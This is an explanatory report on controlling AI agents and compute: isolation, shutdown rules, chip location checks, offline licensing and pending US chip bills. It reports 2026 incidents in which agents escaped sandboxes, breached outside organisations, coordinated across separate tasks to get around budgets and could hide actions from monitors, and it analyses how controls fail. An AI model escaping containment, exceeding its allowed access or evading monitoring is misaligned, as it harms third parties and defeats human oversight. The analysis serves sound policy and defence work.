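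Layers help because an agent has to get through all of them. If it has an independent 5% chance of defeating each of three layers, it has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of defeating all three. Connections add risk because the agent needs only one with a usable flaw. If each connection has an independent 5% chance of containing one, the chance that at least one connection is flawed is 19% with four connections and 64% with 20. These figures are invented, but they show why removing a connection can reduce risk more than inspecting it again.

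OpenAI's tests support this. After the Hugging Face incident, the company cut the number of connections but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication, then had teams of its own agents attack the system. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every remaining service, which gave them limited internet access. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate, which would let agents get around individual budgets.

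In its own assessment, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

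### Isolation failures in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 look like failures of isolation, although in some of them there was no isolation to defeat.

| Incident | Did the operator intend to isolate the agents? | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Yes | Agents found a way out | They breached Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, September | Yes | A model exploited a configuration error | It gained limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot |
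| Anthropic's tests | Yes | A misconfiguration connected the models to the internet | They breached three outside organisations |
| Meta's test | Yes | A testing error connected the model to the internet | It exploited a flaw at another company |
| AISI's tests | No | AISI had switched internet access on | 19 actions outside the scope of the test |

AISI's case has the most detailed figures. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI made 122 runs with seven models and found the 19 actions in 10 of them (8%). Nine of the ten used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one used GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the actions affected real people, but AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and some of its instructions contained errors, so 8% is a poor estimate of how often this would happen in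 ordinary use.

Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the incidents were different kinds of failure that shared a lack of monitoring. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. AISI had no dedicated system for monitoring the tests as they ran, and it learned of the problem when its general monitoring detected unusual network traffic.

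Only OpenAI's two incidents provide much evidence about how well isolation contains a capable agent. The Anthropic and Meta cases show that people make mistakes when setting it up, which is a good reason to test the barriers before each run. A tighter quota would have been a poor substitute for isolation in any of the five incidents, since actions like these can take few tokens.

OpenAI now says that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It relies more on isolation during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and shifts towards monitoring and the model's own behaviour once employees or customers are using the model. Isolation also takes up the developer's time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports substantial engineering work and significant delays to research.

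### Shutdown and suspension

An operator can shut down a single job, an account, a service or a whole training program. In July 2026 OpenAI switched off the service that ran its software environments for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). In August it paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks.

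OpenAI also set a rule for suspending suspicious work. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 360 actions in that hour, and a thousand such agents can take 360,000. The process is much faster than a spending cap that relies on day-old billing data, but far too slow to stop a single destructive command.

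The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which makes it more useful than one that requires staff to prove something is wrong. It also depends on monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing used for the work it covers, so the same chips can do about a sixth less work.

On 20 September, OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models after a model found a way out of its offline environment. It resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI intends to keep it that way until it considers its safeguards adequate. In November, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back from release.

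The pause shows that a leading company can briefly stop its most valuable work. It is weaker evidence that a company would accept a long stop, because OpenAI chose when to begin and end the pause, and an 11-day delay costs far less than a year-long one. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers should slow down, but he considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, mainly to improve security and alignment.

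Shutdown stops only the computing the operator controls. It doesn't undo a deletion or recall stolen data, and programs an agent has already started on another company's servers keep running. If somebody has copied the model's weights, the developer's off-switch has no effect on the copy.

### Hardware belonging to someone else

When people run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer has no account to limit, check or suspend. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. If that lag holds, restricting a hosted model keeps its abilities from the public for only about that long. AISI's tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro showed that the lag varies by task.

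The user's hardware does impose a physical limit. If a server can process 5,000 tokens a second with an open-weight model, an attack that needs 100 million tokens would take about five and a half hours. A single attack therefore needs only one server, but running 10,000 at once would require a data centre, which is expensive and hard to hide.

Ansari notes that when a model runs on someone's own computer, with no connection to a commercial service, there is no shared point at which to monitor it. Controls can then be applied only to the chip, or to the building and power supply around it.

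### Power and allocation

A data centre can't run more chips than it can power. If each chip and its share of the cooling needs 1.5 kilowatts, a site with one megawatt can run about 670 chips at full speed, and a site with 100 kilowatts can run about 67. Software can't get around this, so a power limit is a hard limit on total computing.

Limiting a building's electricity is a crude control. Processing hospital records and running a cyberattack can use the same amount of electricity, so cutting power to a building that does both stops both. The limit also loosens over time, because newer chips do more work per watt. The building's owner can usually change the limit, so it is a poor control on a government or company that has its own power supply.

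Inside a data centre, the operator can be more selective by taking chips away from one job and leaving the rest alone. This works well for a cloud company that wants to stop one customer, but it doesn't restrain the data centre's owner, who decides how to allocate the chips.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are meant to detect smuggling, especially of advanced American chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to check where chips are. Inspectors can visit the buildings that house them, companies can attest to their location, or the chips can respond to electronic signals called pings.

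One way to use a ping is to measure how long the answer takes. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a signal and gets the answer t milliseconds later, the chip is at most

300t / 2

kilometres away, because the signal had to make the trip in both directions. Suppose an exporter sold a chip for use in Singapore, and a server there gets an answer after 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves little, since a congested network can delay the signal. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key that nobody can copy, or another computer near the server could answer in its place.

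A successful check shows where the chip is but not who is using it. A company in China could rent the Singapore chip over the internet and use it as much as it liked without the chip moving.

### Offline licensing as a quota

Offline licensing limits how much computing a chip can do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a cryptographic key that works like a temporary password, unlocking a set amount of work, such as a number of operations. After doing that work, the chip shuts down or slows down until its owner gets another licence.

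The process might work as follows:

1. The owner asks a licensing authority for a licence for a particular chip.
2. The authority signs a message that contains the chip's identity, a serial number and an amount of computing.
3. The owner loads the message into the chip, over a network or from a physical device such as a memory stick.
4. The chip checks the signature, confirms that it hasn't already used this licence, and adds the amount to its balance.
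5. The chip deducts each operation from the balance, and stops or slows down when nothing is left.

This is a prepaid quota. It differs from a quota on a hosted model mainly in where usage is counted and who can add to the balance.

| | Prepaid balance with a provider | Offline licence |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Dollars or tokens | Operations on a chip |
| Where the counter is | On the provider's servers | In the chip's protected memory |
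| How the owner gets more | Pays the provider | Asks the licensing authority |
| What happens at zero | The provider refuses requests | The chip stops or slows down |
| Does it apply to open-weight models? | Only if a provider hosts them | Yes, on licensed chips |

Moving the counter into the chip removes two weaknesses of account limits. A chip's owner can't get a second balance by opening another account, since the balance belongs to the chip. The chip also counts usage as it runs, so the count doesn't depend on late billing data.

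Like other usage limits, a licence restricts the amount of computing but not its purpose, so one strict enough to control training is a very loose limit on misuse. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would take 10^7 seconds, or 116 days of continuous work, to use up a licence for 10^22 operations. A training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would need a thousand such licences, so an authority could notice it from the number required. But if the owner instead used the chips to run a model that needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, a single licence would cover 50 billion tokens, enough for 500 attempts at a network attack of 100 million tokens each.

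The size of the licence also determines how quickly an authority can stop a chip. If the authority refuses to renew, the chip can still use its remaining balance, which may last up to 116 days in this example. Weekly licences cut the delay to seven days at most, but each chip then needs 52 renewals a year instead of about three. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents offline licensing as a "pause button" that governments could use even after the chips are in place, though a chip that isn't connected to anything would stop only when its balance ran out.

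### How ready hardware controls are

Operators already control power and chip allocation in their own data centres. Software from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, can also track processors' locations for government audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use this software, called Fleet Intelligence.

Offline licensing is further from use, although a basic version may not need new chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding it through an update to the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. It estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they have three fairly common security features. The chip must accept only firmware approved by its maker. It must block older versions, or the owner could reinstall the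 one without licensing. It also needs protected memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, so that the owner can't restore a balance the chip has already used.

That estimate covers only the engineering. Offline licensing would also need a licensing authority, a law requiring owners to install the update, and a way to enforce it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* predicts that manufacturers would include licensing in future chips only if a regulation or treaty required it. More than two years after the firmware proposal, the American bills closest to becoming law deal with exports and location, and offline licensing is not among their main provisions.

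### American legislation

On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, agreed to add three bills on chips to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). None is law yet, because Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

| Bill | What it would do |
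|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries |
| Match Act | Further restrict sales to China of equipment for making chips |

News reports differ on whether the Chip Security Act requires location tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says that it mandates location verification. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the version that a House committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March does not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch. ZDNet Korea's account seems closer to the March text, parts of which Rehman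 (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That text requires a "chip security mechanism", but the Commerce Department may accept periodic inspections as one. The department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the word "periodic" doesn't guarantee surprise visits. An owner who knows the date can move smuggled chips back before the inspectors arrive. The Commerce Department could fix this in its rules by requiring inspections at short notice.

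In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, but its announcement about Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

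In January, the same House committee voted 42 to 2 for a separate bill that would require a government licence to export chips above a certain power and ban exports of still more powerful ones to countries of concern (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*). An offline licence would extend government control much further, from the sale of a chip to each block of computing it does afterwards.

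### Objections to hardware controls

**Tampering.** The owner has physical access to the chip and may have months to work on it. According to the 2024 firmware proposal, attacks are possible but would probably need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. If each chip costs $5,000 to modify, modifying a cluster of 10,000 costs $50 million. A firmware flaw that anyone can exploit with a program would be much worse, since exploiting it on 10,000 chips costs little more than exploiting it on one.

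**Chips already sold.** An owner who doesn't want licensing has no reason to install the update. If the world's total computing power doubled each year and every new chip had licensing, unlicensed chips would still make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three. The old chips also become more useful as developers find ways to get the same results with less computing.

A licensing authority would learn who owns which chips and roughly how much they use them. That is less revealing than a provider's record of its customers' prompts, and an authority that never connects to a chip can't see what the chip is computing. Pings reveal more because they show where the owner's equipment is. A bank or a foreign military might refuse to buy a chip that answers signals from an American company.

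Licensing concentrates power in whoever issues the licences, who can shut down a competitor, or another country's hospitals, by declining to renew them. The same shutdowns could happen by accident if the licensing system failed for longer than the chips' balances lasted. A thief who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences. Chips could require signatures from several authorities so that none could issue licences alone, but each authority would then have a veto, and a single hostile government could stop everyone's chips.

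Countries that neither make advanced chips nor host many of them would have little say over hardware controls. Ansari cites work by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that divides the world into a "Compute North", which can govern training, and a "Compute South", which mostly can influence only how people use finished models. Hardware controls would strengthen the first group, while the second has at least some ability to set rules on the use of hosted models.

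### When a hardware control can replace a usage limit

Ansari compares 20 controls on inference with controls on hardware and finds a hardware control that does the same job for nine of them. Rate limiting corresponds to slowing or disabling chips remotely, and suspending a hosted model corresponds to an off-switch built into the chip. Three more controls depend on hardware to work. A rule that a model may run only in certain countries, for example, needs a reliable way to tell where the chips are. No hardware control can replace the other eight.

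Under what Ansari calls the conditional substitution principle, a regulator gets comparable coverage from either member of one of the nine pairs, provided that two conditions hold:

- The activity that the regulator wants to control happens mostly at the stage where the control applies, whether training or inference.
- Developers have only a limited ability to replace computing at one stage with computing at the other.

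The second condition is harder to meet. In Ansari's example, an ability that normally takes 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts when people use it. A regulator that watched only for training runs above 10^25 operations would miss that model, and one that limited only inference could miss a developer who trained more instead. Ansari argues that controls based on evidence from the hardware become more important when developers can easily substitute inference for training or the reverse, because both need chips.

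The principle is useful for deciding at which stage to regulate, but "comparable coverage" is too generous for rate limits, because rate limits and chip controls each cover cases that the other misses. A provider can slow one suspicious account without affecting other customers on the same chip. A control in the chip would slow them all, unless the provider helped to identify the account. But the chip control still works when the chip's owner runs an open-weight model, and a provider's rate limit doesn't.

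Some controls have no hardware equivalent, including output filters, limits on an agent's permissions, and sandboxing. A chip can count operations, but it can't easily distinguish those of an agent reading a database from those of an agent deleting it.

### The controls compared

The table describes each control as operators use it now, except offline licensing, which is a proposal.

| Control | What it counts or removes | Who can change it | What defeats it | How fast it acts | Cost to ordinary users |
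|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limits | Counts requests, tokens or money | The provider, and often the customer by paying more | Extra accounts, stolen keys, other providers, and harm that takes few tokens | Immediately for most rate limits; minutes to a day late for some spending caps | Interrupted work, mainly for heavy users |
| Identity-based access | Removes certain models or features from people who haven't passed a check | The provider | False identities, stolen accounts, and ways around the public model's safeguards | Before first use; after that, only once the provider notices abuse | Less privacy, and rejection of some honest applicants |
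| Isolation | Removes network routes, credentials and shared machines | Whoever sets up the agent's environment | Configuration errors, software flaws and connections left open | In place before the agent acts | The agent can't use the internet or live systems |
| Shutdown | Removes all further computing for a job, account or model | The operator | Late detection, copies of the model elsewhere, and reluctance to lose money | Up to about an hour after a concern arises, under OpenAI's rule | Everyone who relies on the system loses it |
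| Hardware controls | Counts chips, power or operations, or checks a chip's location | The data centre's owner, the chip maker or a licensing authority | Tampering, older chips without the control, and stolen signing keys | Immediately for power; days to months for an offline licence | Higher costs, some loss of privacy, and outages if a renewal fails |
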